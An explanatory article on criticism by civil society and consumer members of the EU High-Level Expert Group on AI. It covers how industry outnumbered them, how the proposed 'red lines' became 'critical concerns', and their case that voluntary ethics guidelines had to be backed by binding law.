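# Criticism by Civil Society and Consumer Members of the EU High-Level Expert Group on AI

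## Who were the civil society and consumer members, and how outnumbered were they?

The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG) was a panel of outside experts that advised the European Commission, the EU's executive, from June 2018 to July 2020. It wrote two main reports. The Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, published on 8 April 2019, is a voluntary code for organisations that build or use AI systems. The group used "trustworthy AI" to mean AI that is lawful, ethical and robust. The Policy Recommendations, published on 26 June 2019, made 33 proposals on policy and investment to EU institutions and national governments.

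A few of the members came from organisations that represent consumers, workers, disabled people or the public's rights online. Several of them signed the Ethics Guidelines but publicly objected that industry held too many seats, that the group had dropped its list of AI uses to rule out, and that a voluntary code could not replace law. The complaint about seats concerns how the Commission set up the group, and it can be checked against member lists, written rules and head counts.

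The European Commission invited applications on 9 March 2018. *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance* (European Commission, 2018), published on 14 June, reported nearly 500 applications and 52 appointments. The group first met on 27 June and published a draft of the Ethics Guidelines that December. More than 500 people commented on the draft. After the group's two main reports, the Commission extended its mandate by a year. According to the Commission's page on the group, the members spent that year testing the Ethics Guidelines, turning them into a self-assessment checklist for developers, and writing a paper on the public sector, healthcare and manufacturing.

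### The members

The Commission's member list of July 2018, which a blogger copied under the title *europa.eu AI* (2018), has five people from civil society organisations on it:

- Fanny Hidvégi, European policy manager of Access Now, an international digital rights organisation
- Ursula Pachl, deputy director general of BEUC, the umbrella body of Europe's national consumer groups
- Thiébaut Weber, confederal secretary of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC)
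- Lorena Jaume-Palasí, executive director of AlgorithmWatch, a German non-profit that studies automated decision-making
- Klaus Höckner, board member of the Austrian Association Supporting the Blind and Visually Impaired

AlgorithmWatch left the group in October 2018, two months before the first draft of the Ethics Guidelines, according to a one-line notice on its website that gives no reason. ANEC, which represents consumers in the setting of technical standards, joined after the first meeting. It is not on the July list or in the attendance record in the European Commission's *Minutes of the 1st Meeting* (2018), but Access Now, ANEC and BEUC's *AI ethics guidance a first step* (2019), a joint press release of 8 April 2019, lists its deputy secretary general, Chiara Giovannini, as a member. ANEC may have taken AlgorithmWatch's place, since the Commission filled vacancies from a reserve list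 and looked for a similar profile where it could.

EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022) reported that ETUC got its seat only when a subsidiary union withdrew to make room. That must have happened by 27 June 2018, because the minutes list Weber as present that day. He was the only trade union representative, as ETUC's *Workers voice in Commission report on artificial intelligence* pointed out in April 2019. He seems to have kept the seat after leaving his union post, because the think tank Bruegel's profile, *Thiébaut Weber*, describes him as a member of the group and a former confederal secretary.

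### The rules for a minority

In its *Call for Applications for the Selection of Members*, the European Commission planned for up to 30 members and said it would aim, "as far as possible", for a balanced representation of know-how and areas of interest. It set no quota for any type of organisation. It then appointed 52 people, so a shortage of places cannot explain why only five or six went to consumer and rights groups. How much so few members can do in a group that size depends on how the group makes decisions.

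Under the European Commission's *Rules of Procedure of the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence*, the group adopted its reports by consensus as far as possible. In a vote, a simple majority of members decided, and anyone who had voted against or abstained could have a document with their reasons annexed to the report. Deliberations were confidential unless a majority chose to open them, though the Commission had to publish agendas and minutes. (The group revised its rules in August 2019, according to the register entry in EU Monitor's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), but both main reports were already out.) The Commission's digital policy department, DG CONNECT, convened the meetings and appointed the chair. Under the call, it was to make the appointment on the group's recommendation, but the minutes of the first meeting record only that the department's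 deputy director general announced the choice of Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a Finnish company chairman, and asked him to take over.

In principle, deciding by consensus protects a minority. Nathalie Smuha, who coordinated the group for the Commission, argued in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that consensus kept any one stakeholder group from imposing its views on the rest. Her role gave her first-hand knowledge of the discussions, but also a stake in how they looked. She added that on the most controversial points the members often did not divide by stakeholder group. Her examples are whether to list human-level general AI as a concern and whether to include a principle of "beneficence", neither of which bears much on what a company may sell. Consensus also lets a large bloc hold out as easily as a small one, and if talks fail and the group votes,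 only the large bloc has much chance of winning. That difference matters for the dispute over the red lines, the uses of AI that some members wanted to rule out.

Smuha reports that every member signed the Ethics Guidelines and that none wrote a dissenting opinion. This is weak evidence that they were content. According to the document's first page, members do not necessarily agree with every statement in it. The formal right to annex reasons applied only to members who had lost a vote, and the group never voted on the Guidelines. Access Now, ANEC and BEUC instead stated their reservations in a press release on the day of publication. They supported the Guidelines as a first step and asked for binding rules.

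### The head counts

*No red lines*, which the journalists Klöver and Fanta wrote when the Ethics Guidelines came out, counted 23 of the 52 members as coming from companies, or 26 with lobby associations included. In 2022, EUobserver counted 26 business representatives, 21 academics, three public agencies and six civil society organisations. Thierry Breton, then the commissioner for the internal market, described a final group of 50 in a written answer of 17 January 2022, *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission*.

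| Count | Industry | Academia | Public bodies | Civil society | Total | Industry share | Industry seats per civil society seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klöver and Fanta, 2019 | 26 | no total given | no total given | 10 (broad definition) | 52 | 50% | 2.6 |
| EUobserver, 2022 | 26 | 21 | 3 | 6 | 56 | 46% | 4.3 |
| Breton, final group | 23 | 17 | 4 | 6 | 50 | 46% | 3.8 |

The counts differ partly because they cover different periods. EUobserver's categories add up to 56, four more than the Commission appointed, most likely because its journalists included both people who had left and their replacements. That would also explain why they counted six civil society organisations, the five on the July 2018 list plus ANEC. Breton, who gave no names, counted only those still there at the end. AlgorithmWatch had left by then, so if the others stayed, his sixth must be someone else, perhaps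 Catelijne Muller, who sat for the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body of employers, unions and other groups.

The remaining differences come from how the members were labelled. Two of the counts include the number 23, but Klöver and Fanta used it for companies alone, whereas Breton's 23 probably includes trade associations, since industry is the only one of his four categories that fits them. Klöver and Fanta's ten "organisations working on consumer protection and civil rights" equals Breton's six civil society members plus his four public ones, so their ten probably included bodies such as the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, which had a seat.

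Another check is to count the affiliations printed on the July 2018 list. Of the 52 members, 16 had company posts and four came from trade associations, a combined 38 per cent. Three more (a founding engineer of Skype, a data mining consultant and a "machine learning expert" with no employer named) could reasonably be counted as business, which would raise the share to 44 per cent. There were five civil society members. Both press accounts place Airbus in the group, but it is not on the list, so industry also had late arrivals.

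In Access Now's *Laying down the law on AI*, published in April 2019, Hidvégi and her colleague Daniel Leufer wrote that the Commission had appointed "a majority of business representatives" and only a handful from civil society. The first claim is wrong if taken literally, because no count puts business above 50 per cent, and it reaches that figure only when trade associations are included. The second claim is right and matters more for the balance of power. Industry was the largest bloc in every full count, and it outnumbered civil society by about four to one in counts that kept public bodies separate. If the 52 members had voted, a majority would have required 27 votes, so a united industry bloc of 26 would have needed one more vote, while the six civil society members would have needed 21 more.

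### Complaints about the selection, and the Commission's reply

Pachl told Klöver and Fanta that the group was "too industry-dominated" for its mandate. She said the software company SAP was in effect represented three times, by its AI expert Markus Noga, by the trade association DIGITALEUROPE, and by the group's chair, Ala-Pietilä, who sat on SAP's supervisory board. The July 2018 list confirms Noga's job and the chair's board seat. The link through DIGITALEUROPE is looser, since the association represented 65 large companies, including Google, Apple and Microsoft.

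She also found it remarkable that the group had no academic expert on data protection. The July list does not give that field for any of the professors, although the Commission's call had listed privacy and data protection as relevant expertise. The French data protection authority, CNIL, sent an observer to the first meeting, but the rules barred observers from voting or helping to formulate recommendations.

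"Only six people representing civil society is very, very low," Weber told EUobserver, and he called the selection undemocratic because nobody knew the criteria. That was an overstatement, since the Commission had published the criteria in the call, and Breton repeated them in 2022: competence in AI and its applications, good English, seniority for people sent by organisations, proven capacity to represent stakeholders for those who spoke for a common interest, and no conflict of interest for those who sat in a personal capacity. It remained unclear how officials had weighed one kind of applicant against another. EUobserver's more damaging finding came from internal documents, which showed that the Commission had at first planned for more civil society experts and fewer corporate ones. The article gives neither the planned numbers nor the reason for the change.

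Breton defended the group's makeup by writing that its two reports covered research, deployment, data protection, business and law as well as ethics, and that the Commission needed companies of different types and sizes from different sectors. Smuha adds that companies' practical experience mattered because they would be the ones applying the Guidelines, voluntarily. Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of DIGITALEUROPE and its representative in the group, called it "a very diverse multi-stakeholder group with members from all types of backgrounds". These points reasonably explain why there were many companies, but they do much less to explain why there were so few consumer and rights organisations, whose subjects were just as varied. For example, one person represented every trade union in Europe, while carmakers, banks, insurers and telecoms firms had their own representatives.

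### Influence inside the room

The number of seats is only an indirect measure of influence, and because the deliberations were confidential, most of what outsiders know about them comes from members who talked to journalists. Pachl said that industry participants, especially Bonefeld-Dahl, were keen to play down the risks of AI. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to Klöver and Fanta. In ETUC's statement from the same month, Weber complained of pressure from "some industry representatives and techno-(over)optimistic members" to underestimate the risks, which suggests that the pressure did not come only from companies. He still called the outcome a good basis for European AI, but he was more critical when he spoke to EUobserver three years later.

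Industry lost two of the disputes that EUobserver uncovered. At one of the first meetings, the members argued over whether to write their drafts in Google Docs. One expert, unnamed in the article, could hardly believe that an EU group on AI would consider it, and the group chose another system. According to EUobserver's sources, Google's representative, Jakob Uszkoreit, also proposed copying a passage from Google's own ethics principles into the EU text. Weber recalled that the members refused. Sabine Köszegi, a professor of labour science in Vienna, said that the principles were fine but that Google's conduct made people angry. Google and Uszkoreit did not respond to EUobserver's questions.

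Civil society also held one post with some influence. The European Commission's *Agenda AI HLEG Meeting* (2018), for 8 November, lists six subgroups, each with two leads. "Cecilia & Ursula" (Bonefeld-Dahl and Pachl) led the one on policy and regulation, and Pachl was the only one of the twelve leads from a civil society organisation. She had a role in drafting the proposals closest to her concerns, but shared it equally with the technology industry's main lobbyist. Klöver and Fanta report that even the preliminary talks became heated, and that the group then suspended discussion of regulation from November because it feared finishing the Ethics Guidelines late.

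DIGITALEUROPE's *High-Level Expert Group unveils new tool for responsible AI* (2020) called the trade association a key member of the group and "instrumental" in the self-assessment checklist. A trade association has reasons to tell its members this, but the claim fits poorly with any suggestion that industry was one voice among many. Michael Veale's *A Critical Take on the Policy Recommendations* (2020) brought the question of who was represented, and with what expertise, into the academic literature as part of a wider critique of the group's second report.

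### Funding and conflicts of interest

Academics are counted separately from industry in the head counts, a division EUobserver questioned. It found that at least nine of the group's academics and civil society members belonged to institutions with funding ties to large technology companies. These institutions included TU Munich, TU Delft, TU Vienna and the French research institute Inria.

It looked most closely at two people. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at Oxford, ran a Digital Ethics Lab funded by Google and Microsoft, and he declared direct funding from Google and Facebook for a paper on AI principles that he published while in the group. In 2019 he also joined an advisory council at Google, which the company cancelled a week after announcing it. Andrea Renda held the Google Chair of Digital Innovation at the College of Europe from 2017 to 2020. He was also a senior research fellow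 at the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank whose corporate members, including Google, Facebook and Microsoft, paid €15,000 a year. Both men denied any conflict. Floridi said he worked with full academic freedom, and Renda said Google had no part in choosing him for the chair and had never interfered.

Access Now also took money from technology companies. Leufer answered that the organisation had criticised industry's dominance of the group and had pushed for regulation and red lines. He said it was "massively critical" when there was reason to be, but was not an anti-tech lobby and worked with companies to improve their practices.

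It is hard to tell what effect the funding had. Mohamed Abdalla, a University of Toronto researcher who has compared the lobbying of Big Tech with that of Big Tobacco, told EUobserver that funding need not change anyone's mind. He thinks critics of the industry are less likely to apply for posts it pays for, so friendlier views end up over-represented. That is plausible for a field as a whole but is weak evidence about any one person. Köszegi, for example, taught at TU Vienna, one of the institutions on EUobserver's list, but objected to Google's text.

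The Commission's safeguard was partial. Experts who sat in a personal capacity had to file declarations of interests, which Breton said officials had scrutinised, but representatives of organisations did not. The Commission refused to give EUobserver the declarations because they contained personal data, so outsiders could not check what the experts had disclosed. In March 2026 a researcher, Manon Sebah, also requested the declarations, along with the list of applicants and the selection committee's minutes and emails, in *AI HLEG Declarations of Interest and internal administrative files*, a request on a public website. The Commission missed its deadline of 25 March and the extended one of 20 April. It has since sent three replies with 21 attachments in total, but Sebah has not yet said on the site whether they include the selection files.

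## What happened to the red lines in the ethics guidelines?

The AI HLEG set out to name some uses of AI that Europe should rule out altogether, but it published the Ethics Guidelines without such a list. Most of the retreat happened within about six weeks at the end of 2018, before the group officially published a draft. The group's own papers show what changed and roughly when, but they contain much less information about who caused the changes.

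### From red lines to critical concerns

According to the minutes of the first meeting, in June 2018, members called for limits on some uses of AI. The slides for an October meeting in Helsinki, the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *AI HLEG Meeting* (2018), divide the future guidelines into four parts: core values, implementation, a checklist based on use cases, and "Red Lines". The slides identify the leaders of the fourth part only as Thomas and Urs. They were Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, so civil society had no part in leading the work.

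Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that he and another member of the expert group were assigned to define what Europe should never do with AI. They held several workshops and settled on a list of uses to rule out, including research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring as practised in China, automated facial recognition to identify people, and AI systems that operate covertly.

The subgroup met again on the morning of 8 November, according to a second set of slides, also titled *AI HLEG Meeting* (High-Level Expert Group on AI, 2018). Both times, it met at the same time as Pachl and Bonefeld-Dahl's subgroup on regulation. The two members, one of whom later complained about the loss of the red lines and blamed the other, were therefore probably both in another room while the subgroup worked. They would have dealt with its list mostly in circulated drafts and full meetings.

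A draft that leaked before the official one still had the old heading. The law firm Freshfields reported in *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines* that the leaked draft contained "Red Lines for the application of AI", a list of uses that "should not happen on EU-territory". On 18 December the group published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), in which the section was called "Critical concerns raised by AI". The members added a note that they had not agreed how far the listed uses were a concern, and asked the public for its views. The heading therefore changed in the 40 days after the November meeting, a period that included a two-day session on 13 and 14 December at which the group was due to agree the draft.

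Changing the heading from red lines to critical concerns changed the list's purpose. Developers who read that something should not happen in the EU know not to build it. For critical concerns, the draft's instruction was to "remain vigilant", and the members wrote that a balance had to be considered between what can and what should be done with AI. They also added conditions to the titles of individual items. Facial recognition came under "Identification without Consent", and the item on scoring covered only scoring "without consent in deviation of Fundamental Rights". A government that scored its citizens with their consent, or believed its scheme respected their rights, could conclude that the item did not apply to it.

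### The draft and the final text

The public consultation closed on 1 February 2019, according to the European Commission's *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018). Agence Europe's *Prudent guidelines on ethical dimension of artificial intelligence* reported that lethal weapons and scoring were among the most disputed subjects. Some respondents found the draft's tone too negative, others too optimistic. The table compares the draft with the final text, published on the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) page.

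| Subgroup's proposal | Draft, December 2018 | Final text, April 2019 | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | "Fundamental ethical concerns"; support for the European Parliament's resolution; a remark that such weapons "can reduce collateral damage" | Same concerns and same support; no remark about collateral damage | Slightly firmer |
| Citizen scoring | "Citizens should never be subject to systematic scoring by government"; a separate warning about large-scale moral scoring by public authorities | No "never"; scoring only with "a clear justification"; the warning extends to private actors | Loss of the one flat prohibition, but wider coverage and a test to pass |
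| Identification by facial recognition | Strong concerns unless existing law or "the protection of core values" clearly warrants it; a default assumption that people have not consented | Must be "clearly warranted in existing law"; verified consent where consent is the legal basis | Closes one loophole, but drops the default in people's favour |
| AI that hides what it is | A person "always has to know" whether they are dealing with a machine | People "should always know"; AI systems "should not represent themselves as humans" | Milder verb, but a more concrete rule |

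On three of the four subjects, the April text is about as strong as the December one, and in places stronger. This fits poorly with the impression Klöver and Fanta give that industry representatives deleted the red lines from a finished document. The large weakening came earlier, between the leaked draft and the published one.

Scoring is the exception. The word "never" appeared in the draft's chapter on fundamental rights, several pages before the critical concerns, so the change of heading in December did not affect it. It was also the closest the draft came to what the subgroup had wanted. The final text replaces it with a test of justification, proportionality and fairness. The test applies to companies as well as governments, which is a real gain, but a government might pass it, whereas the draft had ruled out systematic government scoring whatever the justification.

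On weapons, the group backed the Parliament's resolution of 12 September 2018 in both versions, and Agence Europe described this as support for an internationally negotiated, legally binding ban. The group therefore did endorse a prohibition, but through another institution's text and without the subgroup's proposal to stop research too.

Metzinger overstated the result when he told Klöver and Fanta that the document had no non-negotiable ethical principles left. Smuha points to a passage in the final text that treats certain rights, such as human dignity, as absolute and not to be balanced against other interests. Under another passage, a system "should not proceed in that form" if its developers can find no ethically acceptable trade-off. Metzinger's slides from 19 March 2019, which the European Parliament has put online, show that he knew of this. After a line about there being no non-negotiable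 red lines any more, he conceded that some situations allow no acceptable trade-off.

The final text sets out absolute principles but names no forbidden uses. An authority that wants a scoring system therefore decides for itself whether the system offends human dignity, and it will usually find that it does not. A list of forbidden uses would have removed that discretion, at least for organisations that chose to follow the Guidelines.

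### Who wanted the words out?

Two members have publicly blamed industry. Pachl told Klöver and Fanta in April 2019 that Bonefeld-Dahl had made sure the term "red lines" was removed from the document. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment at the time, and she did not answer EUobserver's questions in 2022.

In 2019, Metzinger said the group's many industry representatives had pushed to erase the term everywhere. Three years later, he told EUobserver that after several meetings Ala-Pietilä, the group's chair and a former Nokia executive, had told him to remove every reference to "non-negotiable" uses. According to Metzinger, industry representatives had issued the ultimatum that "this word will not be in the document, or we are leaving."

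The accounts of these confidential talks agree that industry members wanted the term "red lines" removed, and they come from people with different positions. Pachl spoke for consumers, while Metzinger was an academic member with no organisation's interests to defend. The documents support the timing, since a heading on the November slides was gone by the middle of December. But only Metzinger reports the chair's instruction and the threat to leave, and he does so only in the later interview. The industry members also did not always act as a bloc, since Bergmann, a Zalando employee, had helped to draw up the list. Industry pressure probably led to the term's removal. It is less certain that this took an ultimatum, although one would have been effective in a group that worked by consensus.

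The December draft had a fifth item, on longer-term risks, which Metzinger and others had argued for. It mentioned artificial consciousness, machines that make their own moral judgements, and general AI that improves itself without supervision. The members conceded that such things seemed very distant but argued that the possible harm justified spending money to find out more. Klöver and Fanta report that two academics, Floridi and the ethicist Virginia Dignum, threatened to withdraw, as industry had, if these concerns stayed in. Smuha reports that the argument went on until the last hour of the last meeting before the group adopted the text, and that no other point caused as much discussion. The final version kept a short paragraph calling for regular assessments and moved the examples into a footnote, with the comment that many consider them unrealistic.

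This second quarrel had little to do with the first, though the two are easy to confuse because Metzinger lost both and the press covered them together. The first was about uses of AI that existed or soon would, where a ban could shut somebody out of a market, while the second was about whether some future systems were possible at all. On that question, the members did not divide into industry and the rest. Dignum's later position shows that someone could reject the long-term passage and still support bans, since she was a founder of ALLAI, which later advertised the group's proposed ban on mass scoring.

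### The charge of ethics washing

Metzinger attributed all this to "ethics washing", which he defined on his slides as organising and cultivating ethical debates in order to delay, avoid or replace regulation. He told Klöver and Fanta that as long as the debate goes on, no law disturbs the company's business model. His examples were a new institute for AI ethics in Munich, which Facebook financed, and the principles that companies from Google to SAP were writing for themselves. He thought that politicians sometimes did the same.

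He went further in a newspaper commentary that same April, excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*. He called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", because only people can be trustworthy, and an untrustworthy company with reliable AI would merely misbehave more effectively. He saw the phrase as decoration for an investment strategy. Yet he thought the Ethics Guidelines were a good document, though missing their most useful part. In the same piece he described them as a compromise he was not proud of but "the best in the world on the subject", and in his slides he called them an excellent first step.

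Some respondents to the consultation had raised the same charge. Smuha writes that the group responded by setting up a small legal task force, which went through the draft to separate legal duties from ethical ones. The group also repeated the draft's statement that the Guidelines were not meant to replace or discourage regulation. It added that "trustworthy" applied to the people and organisations around a system as well as the machine.

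Metzinger's definition depends on purpose, which is hard to prove. A company that sells facial recognition has an obvious reason to prefer "concern" to "red line", but it could also sincerely believe that a blanket ban would cover harmless uses. The draft itself mentions detecting fraud and terrorist financing as cases where identifying people is desirable. The effect is easier to judge. Eleven weeks after the Ethics Guidelines, the same group recommended new rules, which would have disappointed anyone who hoped the guidelines would replace regulation. The charge of delay is more plausible, because the group had put its talks on regulation on hold.

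Metzinger wanted to move the debate to the universities, and he proposed giving 12.5 per cent of the planned AI investment to a European ethics hub and a network for education. He too therefore stood to gain from the conclusion that industry should not be writing ethics, though this does not make his account of the meetings false.

### What came back in June 2019

Other members saw the April text as a stage in the work. Gry Hasselbalch, a member of the group and co-founder of DataEthics.eu, set out this view in *A human centric approach to AI* on the day the Ethics Guidelines appeared. She thought the Guidelines did not treat the critical concerns well enough, since they described them "in very general terms", but the group still had to finish its second report and could be specific there. She argued that mass scoring and autonomous weapons needed firm policy and regulation more than ethics.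 Europe had drawn lines before, for example by refusing to fund some kinds of genetic research, and in her view it now had to do so again in several areas of AI. She also thought that talk of industry against civil society was too simple, because each camp had competing interests of its own, but she wanted the group to be far more open about how it had negotiated.

Because she wrote this eleven weeks before the Policy Recommendations came out, it cannot be an excuse made up afterwards, and events partly bore her out. In ALLAI's *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*, the organisation's founders picked out what they considered the most striking proposals. The first is a ban on AI-enabled mass-scale scoring of individuals. Others would have governments:

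- refrain from disproportionate and mass surveillance, and counter commercial surveillance
- refrain from "unjustified" tracking, identification and profiling by biometric recognition, meaning recognition from faces, voices and other bodily traits
- monitor and restrict the development of automated lethal weapons

AI in disguise also came up again. Smuha mentions proposals for possible rules on AI systems identifying themselves, and notes that the group called for exploring binding regulation to address the critical concerns in general.

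By the end of June, all four of the subgroup's subjects had therefore reappeared in a report addressed to the institutions that could legislate on them. The report recommends a ban only on scoring. Its limits on biometrics depend on what counts as "unjustified", and those on surveillance on what counts as "disproportionate". On the fourth subject, it proposes only exploring regulation. Pachl told EUobserver that the group's advice on regulation had come out "rather watered-down".

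The phrase "red lines" returned, but as a task for later. When the recommendations leaked a few days early, the digital security trade association Eurosmart carried a report that the experts wanted to define "red lines" and discuss possible bans on high-risk uses with those affected. Metzinger and Bergmann had received much the same job the previous autumn. In April, Metzinger had concluded that, realistically, only the incoming European Commission could do it.

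"Weakened" best describes what happened to the red lines, because the group never restored the outright prohibitions that its own subgroup had proposed on weapons research, facial recognition and disguised AI. The group's defenders can fairly say that the ban on scoring was "postponed", since it was dropped from the April report and appeared in the June one. That word is too generous for the whole episode, because the October plan put the red lines in the Ethics Guidelines and the outline of the second report had no section for them. They were moved because the group failed to agree, not because it had planned to move them. The critics' word, "removed", is accurate for the heading, the idea of non-negotiable uses and the sentence that said "never", but not for the four subjects, which stayed in every version.

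## Why did these members say voluntary ethics was not enough?

Even if the AI HLEG had kept every red line, a company could have ignored the Ethics Guidelines without breaking any law. According to the European Commission's minutes of the group's first day, 27 June 2018, a participant asked for a legal framework alongside the ethical one, to protect consumers, and wanted the group's mandate to reflect this. The minutes do not name the speaker. It may have been Pachl, who was there and represented consumers (Hidvégi was absent). The Commission agreed only that implementation would "need to cover legal protections". Later that day, in the policy session, members called for "a reactive approach to regulation and compliance", which most naturally means waiting for problems to appear before making rules.

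### The case against relying on ethics

The organisations made their argument publicly when the Ethics Guidelines came out. BEUC's *AI ethic guidance a first step* (2019), a joint release with Access Now and ANEC, states it briefly, and a post by Hidvégi and Leufer for Access Now covers it at greater length.

They objected first that the Guidelines could not be enforced. "Ethics are not enforceable protections," Pachl said in the joint release, and she told Klöver and Fanta that voluntary guidelines were "far too little". A company that endorsed the Guidelines could break them without penalty, and anyone it harmed would have no legal claim under them.

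They also distrusted ethical trade-offs. Smuha reports that the group added a section on handling conflicts between principles after respondents to the public consultation asked for one. Hidvégi and Leufer feared that a company could dismiss the breach of an ethical principle as "collateral damage", whereas human rights must be respected "in all circumstances". They wrote that a possible benefit to society cannot simply justify harm to an individual.

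This is the weakest step in the argument as they put it. The Guidelines treat some rights as absolute, and human rights law allows limits on many others. Access Now itself relied on tests of necessity and proportionality a year later, when it argued that biometric mass surveillance was unlawful. The argument is stronger as a point about who weighs the competing interests. Developers do this themselves under the Guidelines and document the result, whereas under human rights law a person harmed by the system can ask a court to weigh the interests again.

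The group had assumed that law often lags behind technology and that ethics can guide developers in the meantime. Hidvégi and Leufer answered that human rights already fill much of that gap, because they apply to threats to human dignity that no specific statute mentions. They complained that the group had made lawfulness part of trustworthy AI and then left that part out. The group had also warned readers not to treat the Guidelines' list of questions for developers as boxes to tick. Access Now thought developers should instead tick every box for legal and human rights compliance before reflecting on ethics, and that somebody first had to establish what those boxes were.

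Hidvégi and Leufer also wrote that technology companies like to describe damaging uses of their algorithms as "hacks" or "bugs", when the features that make the algorithms profitable for advertising also leave them open to abuse. If so, companies would have to give up income to follow a voluntary code, and those that would lose the most would be the least likely to comply.

The conclusion was that law had to follow, and the joint release asked the European Commission to:

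- map the existing laws that apply to AI and identify the gaps
- update them where needed, particularly on safety, liability, consumer protection and data protection
- evaluate and update enforcement, including redress and market surveillance (authorities' checks on products)
- establish new consumer rights to make algorithms transparent, fair and accountable

In its own post, Access Now repeats the first three demands in nearly the same words, but asks for enforceable assessments of how AI systems affect human rights instead of new consumer rights. The two organisations' positions on this point diverged further over the next year.

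### Why they supported the Guidelines anyway

Hidvégi and Leufer saw value in the Guidelines because the group had derived its four principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability) from fundamental rights in the EU Charter. Legislators could therefore turn them into binding rules more easily than a company's own principles. Both also accepted that ethics still matters once a system is legal, since the law does not settle everything that a developer should or should not build.

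The support was conditional. Hidvégi said trustworthy AI could be a step in the right direction "only if" enforceable safeguards followed. The three organisations probably also had a tactical reason for their support, though none of them stated it. The group had yet to write its advice on regulation, and Pachl was one of the two people due to draft it. Access Now also asked for resources so that civil society organisations could take part in testing the checklist, which suggests it meant to stay involved.

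### Drafting the advice on regulation

The other drafter was Bonefeld-Dahl, whom DIGITALEUROPE (2019) describes as co-rapporteur for the chapter on governance and regulation. Pachl thought the debate had to be about legislation. Klöver and Fanta list the questions this raised, such as who is liable when several companies have worked on a faulty product, how users can challenge a decision made by software, and whether companies must tell customers they are dealing with a machine. DIGITALEUROPE saw little need for stricter laws, so the two drafters disagreed about whether the chapter needed to propose much.

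They also had little time. The group's talks on regulation paused in November 2018 and had not resumed when Klöver and Fanta wrote about the Ethics Guidelines in April, which left at most about eleven weeks before the Policy Recommendations came out. Klöver and Fanta thought the pause served DIGITALEUROPE well because it delayed binding rules, though that does not mean DIGITALEUROPE caused it. The Commission had given 52 people nine months to write the Guidelines, with a second report due soon after, and Smuha says members heavily criticised the timetable.

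According to Smuha, the finished chapter calls for exploring binding rules on the "critical concerns". It also proposes considering three duties for systems that could significantly affect people's lives: traceability (keeping records of how a system reached its result), auditability and oversight before use. *Expert group makes specific recommendations for ethical artificial intelligence*, from Agence Europe, reported that the Policy Recommendations also include a comprehensive mapping of EU laws. This mapping had been the first demand in the joint release. DIGITALEUROPE praised the preference for regulation that is proportionate to risk and builds on existing law. It also said it disagreed with some of the recommendations, but did not name them.

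Pachl later said in EUobserver that this advice came out "rather watered-down". She had helped draft the chapter, so she was partly criticising her own work, but she was also in a position to know what had been removed. The article quotes no earlier draft, so outsiders cannot tell how much that was. The wording does support her, since "explore" and "consider" commit legislators to much less than the joint release had asked for. But industry had compromised too, since the chapter raises the possibility of mandatory audits and was co-drafted by the head of an association that saw little need for stricter laws.

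On the day the Policy Recommendations were published, Access Now objected in *European Union* that their overriding aim was to get as much AI as possible into use as soon as possible. Hidvégi said that Europe instead needed "clarity on safeguards, red lines, and enforcement mechanisms". Access Now welcomed the proposed ban on mass-scale citizen scoring, but wanted the EU institutions to turn it into policy. A press report, *EU should ban AI-powered citizen scoring and mass surveillance, say experts*, also found the scope of the proposals unclear, and asked whether they would stop methods companies already used to track employees' productivity.

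Veale, a legal scholar at University College London, raised the more basic objection that the group had failed to acknowledge the power and infrastructure on which modern information economies rest. Binding rules alone would not meet this criticism, because a law could require every company to explain its algorithms and still leave a few companies in control of the data and computing systems the others depend on. Of the members' own complaints, Access Now's point about the advertising business is closest to his.

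### A refused loan

On 23 October, BEUC's *AI Rights for Consumers* (2019) set out seven rights that BEUC wanted in law. The incoming Commission president, Ursula von der Leyen, had by then promised to propose AI legislation within her first 100 days. BEUC enclosed the paper with a letter, *Telecoms Council meeting on AI and automation* (2019), which called a general legal framework for AI the most urgent step. On 19 December, BEUC presented the same rights to three commissioners in *The EU's approach to regulating artificial intelligence* (2019).

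Credit scoring is one of BEUC's examples. Suppose a bank's software gives a loan applicant a low score, partly because of where she lives and what she buys, and a bank employee then signs the refusal. BEUC's German member, vzbv, says in its position paper *Algorithmic Decision Making for the Benefit of Consumers* (2019) that the employee's final decision in credit scoring is "often only a formality".

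If the bank follows the Ethics Guidelines, the applicant should be able to demand an explanation, because the decision has a significant effect on her life. If it does not, she has to rely on existing law. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to automated decisions. BEUC read it as covering only fully automated decisions that use personal data, with exceptions such as consent. On that reading, the employee's signature alone could defeat her claim.

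| BEUC's proposed right | Nearest point in the Ethics Guidelines | What the right would add for the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency, explanation and objection | Explainability; human oversight | The bank must tell her in advance what data it will use and why. She can object, ask for human intervention and contest the result, even if an employee had the final say |
| Accountability and control | Auditability | The bank must be able to show that it obeys the law, and an authority can inspect the scoring software |
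| Fairness | Fairness | The rules apply to the outcome as well as to the handling of her data |
| Non-discrimination | Avoidance of unfair bias | Protection extends to stand-ins for characteristics such as skin colour, for example a neighbourhood |
| Safety and security | Resilience to attack | Little, because this right mainly concerns products |
| Access to justice | Redress | She can seek redress, consumer organisations can represent everyone affected, and the bank risks sanctions |
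| Reliability and robustness | Accuracy; quality of data | The bank must use proper training data and check for biases and errors |

Every right in the table has a counterpart in the Guidelines, so BEUC had few objections to their content. It wanted the applicant to be able to insist on these rights and an authority to be able to check that they were respected. To show that the public agreed, BEUC cited a vzbv survey in which nearly 80 per cent of consumers said that supervisory authorities should be able to check whether automated decisions comply with the law. This supports the demand for oversight but is little evidence of public support for the other rights.

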